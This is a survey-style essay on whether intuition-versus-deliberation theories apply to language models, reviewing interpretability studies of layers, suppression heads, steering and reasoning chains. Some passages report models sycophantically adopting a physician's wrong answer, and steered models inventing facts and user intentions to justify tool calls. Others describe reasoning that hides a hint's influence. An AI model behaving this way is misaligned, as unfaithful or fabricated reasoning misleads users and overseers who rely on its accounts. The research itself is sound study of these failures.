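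Better decoding tools may not make the earliest layers readable. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, decodes a layer by estimating how changes to its activations affect the model's current and later outputs, averaged over many contexts. Even with this correction, readings from roughly the first third of the model were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Change of mind uses the lowest value of d at any layer, so one unreliable reading from an early layer can determine the score. A lure that leads for several middle layers, as in OLMo-2 13B, is considerably better evidence that the tempting answer comes first.

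### When later layers replace a correct answer

If late layers acted as a check on early ones, they should usually improve the answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a case where late layers make it worse. They gave 11 models text classification tasks, each preceded by up to 40 labeled examples. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, as if every vegetable were labeled "sport".

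With either correct or false examples, accuracy followed a similar course through the early layers. At a critical layer the two diverged, and with false examples accuracy then fell. In GPT-J the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. Halawi and colleagues then disabled parts of the model after layer 16 and measured average accuracy on 14 datasets:

| GPT-J | Correct examples | False examples |
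|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Without the late layers | 64.0% | 47.7% |
| Without the late attention heads | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Without the other late components | 65.8% | 38.0% |

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing the late heads helped almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, so these heads seem to cause most of the damage. Some of them attend to earlier examples similar to the current item and copy their false labels. Disabling five such heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples on average, while disabling five random heads barely helped.

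This finding does not depend on the logit lens alone, because disabling components changes the model's real output. Belrose and colleagues found the same rise and fall with the tuned lens in three other models.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view, can follow the same order. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), some prompts attributed a wrong answer to a board-certified physician. The suggestion had no measurable effect on Gemma-2-9B's provisional answers until layer 28 of 42, where the probability of the correct answer fell sharply and that of the physician's answer rose sharply. When the source had less authority, the wrong answer never overtook the correct one. The physician's answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B.

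The logit lens can only show the layer at which a change of answer appears. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also patches activations between runs with and without the user's opinion, and links sycophantic answers to the late layers.

Not every model works this way. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B the signal for the correct answer peaked before the last layer and then weakened, but in Llama-3.1-70B it kept rising until the last layer. Halawi and colleagues, however, did not find that model size affected the harm from false examples.

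These experiments don't use the conflict items of the reasoning literature, and a model that copies false labels is arguably doing what the prompt implies. They are still a problem for the idea that early layers supply tempting answers and late layers correct them, because the physician's wrong answer is clearly a lure and comes after the correct one. A defender of the theory could reply that deliberation sometimes corrupts a good intuition, as Meyer and Frederick argue it does in people. But if late layers can either correct or corrupt an answer, the layer mapping no longer predicts which answer should come first.

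Most of the results fit a simpler description, in which earlier layers favour whatever is generally associated with the words in the question and later layers add what is specific to the prompt. Chicago is strongly associated with Illinois, so the correct answer, Springfield, appears only after the model has used the fact that the question asks for a capital. When the prompt includes false examples or a mistaken physician, the wrong answer appears second because the misleading information is specific to the prompt, while the general association is correct.

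If this description is right, "man" should lead for a carpenter who is somebody's grandmother until the model takes account of "grandmother". The leading answer should therefore change more than it does for a carpenter who is a grandfather, but Hu and colleagues did not find this on the gender items.

### Are later layers like later moments of thought?

The comparison with people assumes that moving through the layers is like thinking for longer. Some evidence for this comes from *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with measurements of people reading. Earlier layers corresponded better to a fast measure, how long readers' eyes rested on a word, and later layers to slower measures such as the N400, a brain response to words that don't fit their context.

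Hu and colleagues tested the link with their own questions. They recorded the keystrokes of 56 people who typed the names of capitals and the response times of 41 who chose between two cities. They also used existing data on syllogisms and on how directly 108 people moved a computer mouse towards an animal's category.

They first predicted each measure of human behaviour from the model's final layer alone, using quantities such as its confidence in the correct answer. They then added one measure of how the answer developed across the layers, such as change of mind. This often improved the predictions of people's accuracy and response times, though many of the measures explained almost nothing by themselves. Larger models were better predictors for the syllogisms and the two-city questions, but worse for the animals.

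The improvement shows that intermediate layers contain information about which questions people find difficult, but not that people and models find them difficult for the same reason. People may hesitate over the capital of Illinois because they think of Chicago before Springfield, or because they have rarely needed to know the answer. A model could also settle on rare facts in later layers even when no tempting wrong answer competes with them. Hu and colleagues compare only summaries of the two processes and do not match particular layers to particular moments in human thinking.

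Depth in a network also differs from time. A person can answer at once or stop to think, but a 32-layer model runs all 32 layers for every token, even when its prediction settles early. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the layer at which the prediction settles as a measure of effort. In GPT-OSS-120B, predictions of words such as "and" often settled in shallow layers, while predictions of the number after an equals sign settled in much deeper ones.

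Hurrying people usually makes them less accurate. Halawi and colleagues did something similar to GPT-J by removing its late layers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when the examples in the prompt were correct, but rose by about 10 when they were false. Whether extra layers help therefore depends on what information they bring in, and depth alone is a poor stand-in for deliberation.

Researchers can also look for two types of processing within a forward pass by comparing representations instead of layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to pick out a small set of concepts that a model could put into words. With this set suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The set has a limited capacity and operates mainly in the middle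 layers. This distinction is closer than a split between early and late layers to Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 processing, which depends on working memory. It would also give the theory a more specific prediction, that suppressing these representations should bring back lure answers on conflict items while leaving no-conflict items mostly unaffected.

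## Can models suppress a tempting answer?

The default-interventionist model requires a process that suppresses the tempting answer. Language models contain components that lower the probability of particular words, and adding such a component can correct a specific error. But the evidence comes from tasks involving forbidden words, repeated names and redefined terms, and it is unclear how far it applies to reasoning puzzles.

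### Forbidding the obvious word

A simple way to look for suppression is to forbid a model from using the word it is about to produce. In the main experiment of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave one-word answers to 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is ___". Each prompt also appeared with a prohibition, here "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer."

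The study measures the pressure towards a word by P₀, the probability that the model's answer starts with that word when nothing forbids it. Because "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS" all count, with or without a space in front, P₀ is a sum over the variants v:

P₀ = Σ P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". P₁ is the same probability with the prohibition in place, so P₀ − P₁ measures suppression. The researcher sampled 16 answers to each forbidding prompt:

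| Pressure (P₀) | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve summarises the trend, although individual prompts vary widely around it:

p(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The failure rate rises from 5% with no pressure to 45% at full pressure, so stronger temptations are harder to suppress. Dual-process theory would predict this, but so would a theory in which a single process weighs cues.

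Among prompts of similar pressure, the prohibition also suppressed the word less when the model failed than when it complied, by 63 percentage points. At pressures of 0.8 and above, it lowered the word's probability by 90 points when the model complied and 19 when it failed. At pressures below 0.2, it lowered the probability by 2 points when the model complied and raised it by 41 when it failed.

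Much of this gap follows from the definition of failure. A prompt counts as a failure if the model's top answer contains the forbidden word, so the word must still be probable. The definition also explains most of the rise at low pressure, since a word that starts below 20% usually has to gain probability to become the top answer. The definition doesn't guarantee that such failures occur, but in 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure prompts, the model's top answer was the forbidden word, probably because of the prohibition. Most failures don't happen this way, though. The prohibition raised the word's probability in only 27% of all failures, compared with 13% of successes.

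On high-pressure prompts, the logit lens shows something like an override in the last few layers. When the model complied, the forbidden word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, but it kept rising when the model failed.

The final layer both raises and lowers the word's score. Its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, added 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, while its attention heads subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Successes and failures therefore differed more in how much the layer added (2.7) than in how much it subtracted (0.4), which doesn't fit well with the idea of a dedicated mechanism for suppressing the word.

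The researcher used activation patching to find out which layers carry the effect of the prohibition. This meant copying activations from the run without the prohibition into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Patches before layer 18 did almost nothing. In successes, patches up to layer 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 7 points, but patching layer 26 raised it by 24 points and patching layer 27, the last, raised it by 38. In failures, patches from layer 20 onwards lowered the probability by 5 to 15 points.

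The effect at layer 27 is automatic, because the activations that leave the last layer completely determine the next token. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative, because it shows that the last two layers could still use the instruction from the rest of the prompt to suppress most of the word's probability, even when the model reached that point in the state it would have had without the prohibition. This is good evidence of late suppression, but only in one model giving one-word answers.

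### Heads that suppress repeated words

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already described an attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses words without any instruction. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

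The head automatically lowers the probability of a word whenever earlier layers predict it and it is already in the text, whether or not the word is wrong. In some narrow tasks, similar heads lower the probability of the correct answer. Although this resembles a small override, because a later part of the network counteracts an earlier one, Evans and Stanovich's definition places such an autonomous process closer to Type 1 than Type 2, so finding suppression in a network does not by itself show deliberation.

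*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows that Pythia models favored a repeated name early in training, before they had learned to suppress it. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, and it must predict that person's name. The correct answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. All nine further training runs at this size had a similar dip, and in the original run the model's general next-word predictions improved throughout.

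At the lowest point, some attention heads were already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the first mention of that name in the input to those heads, the heads' output shifted towards the new name. The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model was barely active, with less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and was 93% at the end of training.

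They then transplanted the finished version of this head into the early model and left everything else alone. They also tested the finished model without the head's specific contribution:

| Model | Gap between early and finished model closed by the transplant | Early model's accuracy after the transplant | Finished model's accuracy without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 35% | 69% | 78% |
| 410M | 68% | 89% | 90% |
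| 1B | 41% | 81% | 99% |

The transplant is strong evidence that weak suppression can cause a specific wrong answer. The last column shows that other components also help the finished models. However, copying develops before suppression over the course of training, whereas the default-interventionist model describes a lure that precedes suppression while someone solves a single problem. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data.

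*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a similar mechanism in syllogisms. GPT-2 Medium received the premises "All A are B" and "All B are C" and had to complete "Therefore, all A are". Early layers favoured B, which repeats the first premise. An attention head in the middle of the network then suppressed B, and the prediction shifted to C. The paper reports similar suppression in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models.

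This is the closest result to an override in logical reasoning, but B is an odd lure. "All A are B" is one of the premises, so it follows from them, and the model is suppressing an uninformative answer rather than an invalid one. Nor does world knowledge make B tempting. When Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with real words, the same circuit was still necessary, but other heads carrying world knowledge also influenced the answer. Their influence may be a source of belief bias, but it doesn't show that the model has to suppress a believable conclusion.

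### Suppressing one answer and finding another

To override a tempting answer, a model has to suppress it and produce a better one. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) separated these two steps by giving familiar words new meanings. A model might be given a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest" and the tempting one is "hospital". In a control prompt, a word such as "class" replaces "doctor", so nothing makes "hospital" tempting.

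Wang measured the model's preference as log P(forest) − log P(hospital). In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, this preference was 16.8 with the control prompt and 8.0 when the word was "doctor". The model still strongly preferred the correct answer, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the interference. All 11 models showed some interference on average. The interference was greater when the usual association was stronger, except when the new meaning was the word's opposite.

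In five small models, Wang tried to undo the interference on those opposites by copying in activations from the control prompt. Patching the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question word together restored between 92% and 106% of the lost preference. When the patch for the new meaning came from a different item, the tempting word's score still fell, but the correct word's score fell much further, so weakening the temptation was not enough. Similarly, telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra removed far more lure answers than it added correct ones.

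Models can be much worse than people at suppressing a tempting answer. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a written version of the Stroop task, in which a label states the word's colour. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflict items, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. The gap between models and people was smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

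The evidence that models have one general ability to inhibit responses is weak. If they did, a large deficit in the Stroop task should extend to similar tasks. But in the go/no-go task, which requires responding to one colour and withholding a response to others, models responded wrongly 25.4% of the time and people 21.4%, a difference that could be chance. Grouping the study's 13 tasks by type, with Stroop and go/no-go under cognitive control, also predicted models' scores no better than random groupings did.

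### Telling a model not to think of something

In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, they asked the model to describe an Arctic environment and told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or left the bear out of the prompt.

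Across 17 concepts, the model named the concept in 48.3% of its texts when told to include it, in 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when told to avoid it. The instruction to avoid the concept worked far better than the one to avoid "Paris", probably because there are many ways to describe the Arctic but only one obvious answer to a question about the French capital.

The forbidden concept was still present inside the model. Probes detected a concept most strongly when the model had to include it, less strongly when the model had to avoid it, and least when the prompt left it out. In the last token's activations, the difference between forbidden and absent concepts was greatest at layer 3 and shrank in later layers. Probes also detected a forbidden concept when the prompt only described it, for example as a large white Arctic mammal, so they were not just detecting its name.

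These results show that the forbidden concept persists, but not that it becomes stronger than the requested one, as in the rebound Wegner described. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test whether the remaining signal affects the model's output. Texts written under a prohibition were only slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without one.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a rebound in most of nine open models, meaning that a forbidden word was more probable soon after the prohibition than after a long stretch of filler text. But any recently mentioned word may be more likely to recur, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forbidding it. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. Size alone doesn't explain the exception, because the study included an older model of about the same size, GPT-NeoX-20B.

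In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched a vector for that word. The match was weaker when the models were told not to think about the word, but in most models it still exceeded the baseline for other words.

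In the Claude 3 models, the representation was still above baseline at the final layer. In Claude Opus 4.1, one of the newest models tested, it had faded to baseline by that layer, so it had little chance of affecting the next word. Opus 4.1 seems better at keeping a concept active without moving towards saying it. A concept staying active is therefore weak evidence that suppression failed. Overriding a tempting answer only requires not giving it, and a person who rejects "10 cents" can still remember having thought of it.

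### Do models register conflict?

Suppression would be more like an override if a model applied it in response to a conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* showed that activations can carry information about conflict, but finding that information doesn't show that the model uses it.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* comes closer to testing use. The researchers told models, for example, that the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital and let them reason before answering. They scored how strongly a model represented each answer by inserting its activations into a separate prompt that asked it to describe something, then checking whether the answer appeared in the description. They averaged these scores over layers and over the written reasoning.

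The model's final answer tended to match the belief with the higher score. Amplifying the weaker belief during the reasoning moved the final preference in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases (chance is 50%), so these representations influence the answer.

The conflict score at each point in the reasoning combines the strengths of the two beliefs, φ₁ and φ₂:

c = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

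Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give a conflict of 0.27, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.018. When told to trust the user, Llama-3.3-70B adopted the user's suggestion in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When it was told to trust its own knowledge, adoption fell from 11% in low-conflict cases to 7% in high-conflict ones.

If a high score only meant that the model represented the suggestion strongly, adoption should have risen under both instructions. The opposite trends are better evidence that the model uses conflict to determine when an instruction applies. But they are still correlations, and because the score covers text the model wrote, a model that spells out the disagreement may both get a high conflict score and be more likely to apply the instruction.

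Another approach is to look for hesitation by measuring entropy, which is how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), Qwen3-4B had to infer a rule from worked examples and write out its reasoning. Its average entropy was 0.095 when the examples agreed and 0.116 when some were corrupted. The model was less certain when the examples conflicted, but that could be because corrupted examples make the rule harder to infer, and none of the problems had a tempting wrong answer.

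Studies of reasoning length have a similar limitation. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that five reasoning models tended to write more on abstract puzzles that people took longer to solve, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning length was linked to human response times even after adjusting for question length. Both results concern difficulty in general rather than conflict. To isolate conflict, researchers would need to compare entropy or reasoning length between CRT or syllogism problems and matched versions without conflict, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

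### How close is this to an override?

A model told to avoid a word is given the word to suppress, but a model solving the bat-and-ball problem has to notice for itself that the tempting answer, 10 cents, is wrong. A model could therefore be very good at following prohibitions and still never detect the mistake.

The tasks also differ in which answers they accept. When the prompt forbids "Paris", the correct capital, almost any other word succeeds. In the bat-and-ball problem, the model has to replace the tempting answer with one particular number. The Stroop, glossary and repeated-name tasks also require a specific answer, but finding it takes much less reasoning.

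None of these experiments shows suppression failing on a CRT problem or on a syllogism with a believable but invalid conclusion. The accuracy gaps that Poddar and colleagues measured on syllogisms could come from failed suppression, a general bias towards one response, or an inability to do the logic.

A direct test could use new versions of the lily-pad puzzle, whose lure is not a step towards the correct answer. Researchers would take a model that solves these puzzles without written reasoning, look for components that lower the lure's score, and disable any they find. The theory predicts that the lure answers should return, while no-conflict problems and puzzles without a lure should be mostly unaffected. If the model instead made a mixture of errors, those components were probably helping with the calculation. If no components lowered the lure's score, the model would be getting the answer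 right without an override.

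## Does written reasoning correct a first answer or defend it?

Written reasoning does both, depending largely on the task. On maths problems, language models usually cannot give the answer until they have written out much of the working. When a model has to decide whether to use a tool, or has been given a hint about the answer, researchers can often predict its choice before it writes anything, and the reasoning then tends to support that choice.

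If direct answers are Type 1 and written reasoning is Type 2, then written reasoning should reduce lure errors more than other errors. Two recent studies found something closer to the opposite, though both results have explanations that don't involve intuition.

### Reasoning about surprising findings

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 findings from economics and social science. Some were obvious, such as the benefits of smaller school classes. Others were counter-intuitive, such as the rise in late pickups after daycare centres in Israel began to fine parents for them. The models answered each question under several prompts, including one that asked for the answer alone and one that told them to think step by step.

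The paper reports the benefit of reasoning as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 50% means odds of 1. Step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds by 17.3 on obvious cases. The interaction term of 0.278 means that the multiplier was only 0.278 times as large on counter-intuitive cases:

17.3 × 0.278 ≈ 4.8

A model that started at 50% would therefore reach about 95% on an obvious case and 83% on a counter-intuitive one.

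These ratios partly depend on yes/no questions that the models nearly always got right, which left little room for improvement. The remaining questions offered three options: increase, decrease or no significant change. On these, reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings and by 13.8 points, from 70.0% to 83.8%, for counter-intuitive ones. According to He, the gain was smaller for counter-intuitive findings because written reasoning only partly inhibits the model's intuitions.

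But strong intuitions should also have made the direct answers less accurate on counter-intuitive cases than on obvious ones, and apparently they did not. The reported averages imply that direct accuracy on obvious cases was between about 70% and 73%, almost the same as on counter-intuitive ones. With reasoning, accuracy on obvious cases rose to at least 96%. The content effect was therefore close to zero when the models answered directly and at least 12 points when they reasoned.

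The wording of the questions may explain this. The three-option questions were about what would have happened if the policy had *not* been introduced, so the model had to reverse the policy's effect. On an obvious case, a model that fails to reverse the effect gets the answer wrong. On the daycare question, a model that wrongly predicts that fines reduce lateness and also fails to reverse the effect gives the correct answer, "decrease", because lateness would have been lower without the fines. If reasoning mainly makes models more likely to reverse the effect, it will help more on obvious cases whether or not it inhibits a first answer. Consistent with this, when the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease" rather than "no significant change".

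The sample is also small, with only eight counter-intuitive questions among those with three options. Three people who independently predicted the findings agreed only modestly. GPT-5.2 answered those eight questions correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the older GPT-4.1, so the problem is much smaller in the strongest model tested. The most cited findings were no easier than the others, and the paper interprets this as a sign that models have the knowledge but fail to use it. Asking the models directly what each study found would test that better.

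### When thinking produces the lure

In Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, reasoning seems to have caused lure errors. They gave models eight cognitive reflection puzzles, half from a published test and half from a newly assembled one. One of the published puzzles asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The lure is 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Each model answered as 150 different people, which makes 1,200 answers per setting:

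| Model | Lure answers with thinking on | Lure answers with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended thinking, never gave the lure answer. Taken at face value, the first two rows contradict the usual mapping, because the supposedly intuitive mode was almost perfect and the errors returned in the deliberate mode.

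The obvious explanation is that the models were playing the people described in their prompts. Each prompt gave a person's age, personality, enjoyment of thinking and level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4. A model playing someone at level 0 should give wrong answers, and thinking can help it work out which wrong answer that person would give.

Several results support this explanation. Lures became much rarer as the assigned level rose. In the three models that gave lures in the full experiment, correlations between scores on the two sets of puzzles ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, compared with 0.36 in people. Most of their simulated people got either everything right or almost everything wrong, as if the model played one type of character on every puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave lures when the prompt said that plausible wrong answers counted as correct role performance. Half of the simulated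 people in that test, all with low assigned levels, gave at least one, and lures made up 10.2% of the answers.

This kind of acting does not require thinking. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave lures in 21.3% of its answers at its minimal thinking setting, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave hardly any at either setting. The effect of thinking therefore depends on the model. Testing the models on the same puzzles without a persona would show whether thinking ever produces lures when the only task is to answer correctly.

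If the models were playing a role, their lure answers are poor evidence of intuition. Imagining how a less reflective person would answer, while knowing the correct answer, is a good example of cognitive decoupling, so Type 2 processing may have produced these answers.

### Choices that precede the reasoning

Written reasoning can correct or defend a first answer only if the model has one before the reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for one in two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of software tools, and had to decide whether to call one. The researchers trained probes to predict this decision from the model's activations just before the first word of reasoning.

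On two benchmarks, the probes would correctly rank a case in which the model went on to call a tool against one in which it did not more than 90% of the time. The decision a probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read at the end in over 80% of cases. In the rest, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early reading may have been wrong.

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models. They averaged the activations before tool calls (μ₊) and before other responses (μ₋), then added the difference to the model's activations h:

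h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. Steering at the strongest settings reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, whereas a vector from an unrelated task reversed none.

When steering caused a tool call, the written reasoning usually justified it. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it still wrote that the tool only changed the volume, but concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the changes in reasoning. On one benchmark, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, they judged that the model had invented facts,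 values or user intentions to support the call.

This is good evidence that models can rationalise, but weaker evidence that the decision made before the reasoning determines the outcome. The researchers took their vector from activations before the reasoning, but they also added it throughout the reasoning, so they were still steering the model while it deliberated. This may also be why Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with thinking on (26% to 62% of decisions reversed) than with it off (18% to 29%), even though a deliberate check ought to have made it harder.

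Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a more natural example in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as telling the model that an expert favoured option A. They then compared the same model's answers with and without hints, excluding reasoning that mentioned the hint. Probes on the model's activations before it began reasoning predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did from the finished reasoning.

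However, the probe could make accurate predictions even if the model had not yet decided on an answer. A model that is unsure of the answer is more likely to follow a hint, so the probe might be detecting uncertainty.

### The car-wash question

The car-wash question has a lure in the usual sense, unlike tool choices and hinted questions. A person who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance makes walking tempting, but the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B this question 210 times. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times.

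Nine of the 10 correct answers came from the 105 attempts with thinking on, so reasoning helped a little. It seemed to help much more in an early version of the experiment, because a limit of 1,024 tokens ended many of the attempts before the model had recommended anything, which lowered the count of wrong answers. The apparent extra benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

In one typical attempt, the model weighed walking speed, weather and effort. It then wrote "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." but moved on without working out where the car was, the one fact that decides the question. It ended by recommending walking. The model does not appear to argue against the correct answer anywhere in this text. It treated the question throughout as a choice between two ways to travel a short distance.

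Jo then looked for the answer inside the model using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo asked the oracle whether the model would output "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" for 17% of readings from unrelated prompts. For readings taken just before the recommendation appeared, it answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 attempts that ended with "walk" and in 5 of the 6 that ended with "drive".

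The last result is what the default-interventionist model predicts, with walking as the default even when the language model eventually overrides it. But six attempts are very few, and the oracle was unreliable on them, answering "drive" in only three of the six when it read activations that included the start of a recommendation to drive. Its accuracy also depended on the question's wording. When the language model was already recommending walking, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if Jo asked what answer the model was going to give.

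The unrelated prompts are not an ideal baseline either, because they covered topics such as recipes and philosophy. The word "walk" near the reading can't explain every "walk" answer, since the oracle often gave that answer when both words were nearby. A better baseline would be a question about a short trip for which driving is the obvious choice. If the oracle answered "walk" there too, it would be detecting the topic of the question instead of the model's preferred answer.

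### The commitment boundary

Researchers can also interrupt a model's reasoning to find out when it settles on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. This resembles the two-response paradigm, except that researchers can ask for an early answer at every point in the same chain of thought.

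They measured the model's confidence, pᵢ, as the probability of the most likely next token when forced to answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Suppose a model's confidence is 10% before it writes anything, then 12%, 15%, 85%, 88% and 90% after each of five sentences. The largest increase, 70 points, comes with the third sentence, so that sentence is the boundary. The last two add only 5 points in total.

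This definition gives every chain a boundary, even one in which confidence rises steadily. The result is interesting because the boundaries were sharp. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence on maths problems was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the benchmark, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's. After the boundary, the models often wrote sentences that seemed to doubt or recheck the answer, but forcing an answer at any later point gave nearly the same result.

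The researchers also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed intact in 95% of cases. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it, the answer stayed intact in only 61%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%.

The comparison is not quite fair, because removing the later text also removed any chance to repair the damage. If changes after the boundary can alter 28% of answers, the later text has some effect.

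Garcia (2026) reports another complication in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Garcia gave models solutions to primary-school maths problems in which the steps were correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line 63% of the time and the 7B version always did, but the 32B version almost never did. When the steps were wrong and the last line was right, the 3B version still gave the right answer 95% of the time.

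So altering a piece of text can change the answer just because the answer is written there. If the boundary is often the sentence where a model first writes its answer, changing numbers up to that point may corrupt the answer as well as the working. The boundary would then mostly mark the end of a calculation, and the later sentences would check or repeat the result.

That would be very different from deciding first and reasoning afterwards. Scalena and colleagues also left out problems that the model could already solve without reasoning, so their sample contains only problems on which writing helped. The sample therefore cannot show how often models have the answer from the start.

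Some chains did contain something like a first answer that the model later replaced. Before the boundary, the model was sometimes confident in a different answer, which the researchers call a mid-guess. On one set of maths problems, separate attempts by gpt-oss-20b at the same problem shared most of their mid-guesses. These might be lures that the model corrected, or just intermediate results, like the $14 in the kettle-and-mug puzzle. Lily-pad puzzles would help tell the two apart here too.

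### Step-by-step computation

Garcia also interrupted models while they solved problems themselves. If they had decided on an answer at the start, they should have been able to give it early. Instead, accuracy on 200 problems grew with the working:

| Model | Question only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
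| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

Accuracy after the first step was 3.5% of accuracy after the full solution for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger one, so few of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step. By contrast, people who solve the bat-and-ball problem often have the correct answer from the start.

This is strong evidence that the models needed the written reasoning, but these problems take several calculations and aren't designed to suggest a particular wrong answer. Someone multiplying three-digit numbers on paper also has no answer to give after the first line. The result therefore rules out that the models committed to an answer early on this kind of problem, but it doesn't show that they overrode a first answer.

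### Does longer reasoning spoil correct answers?

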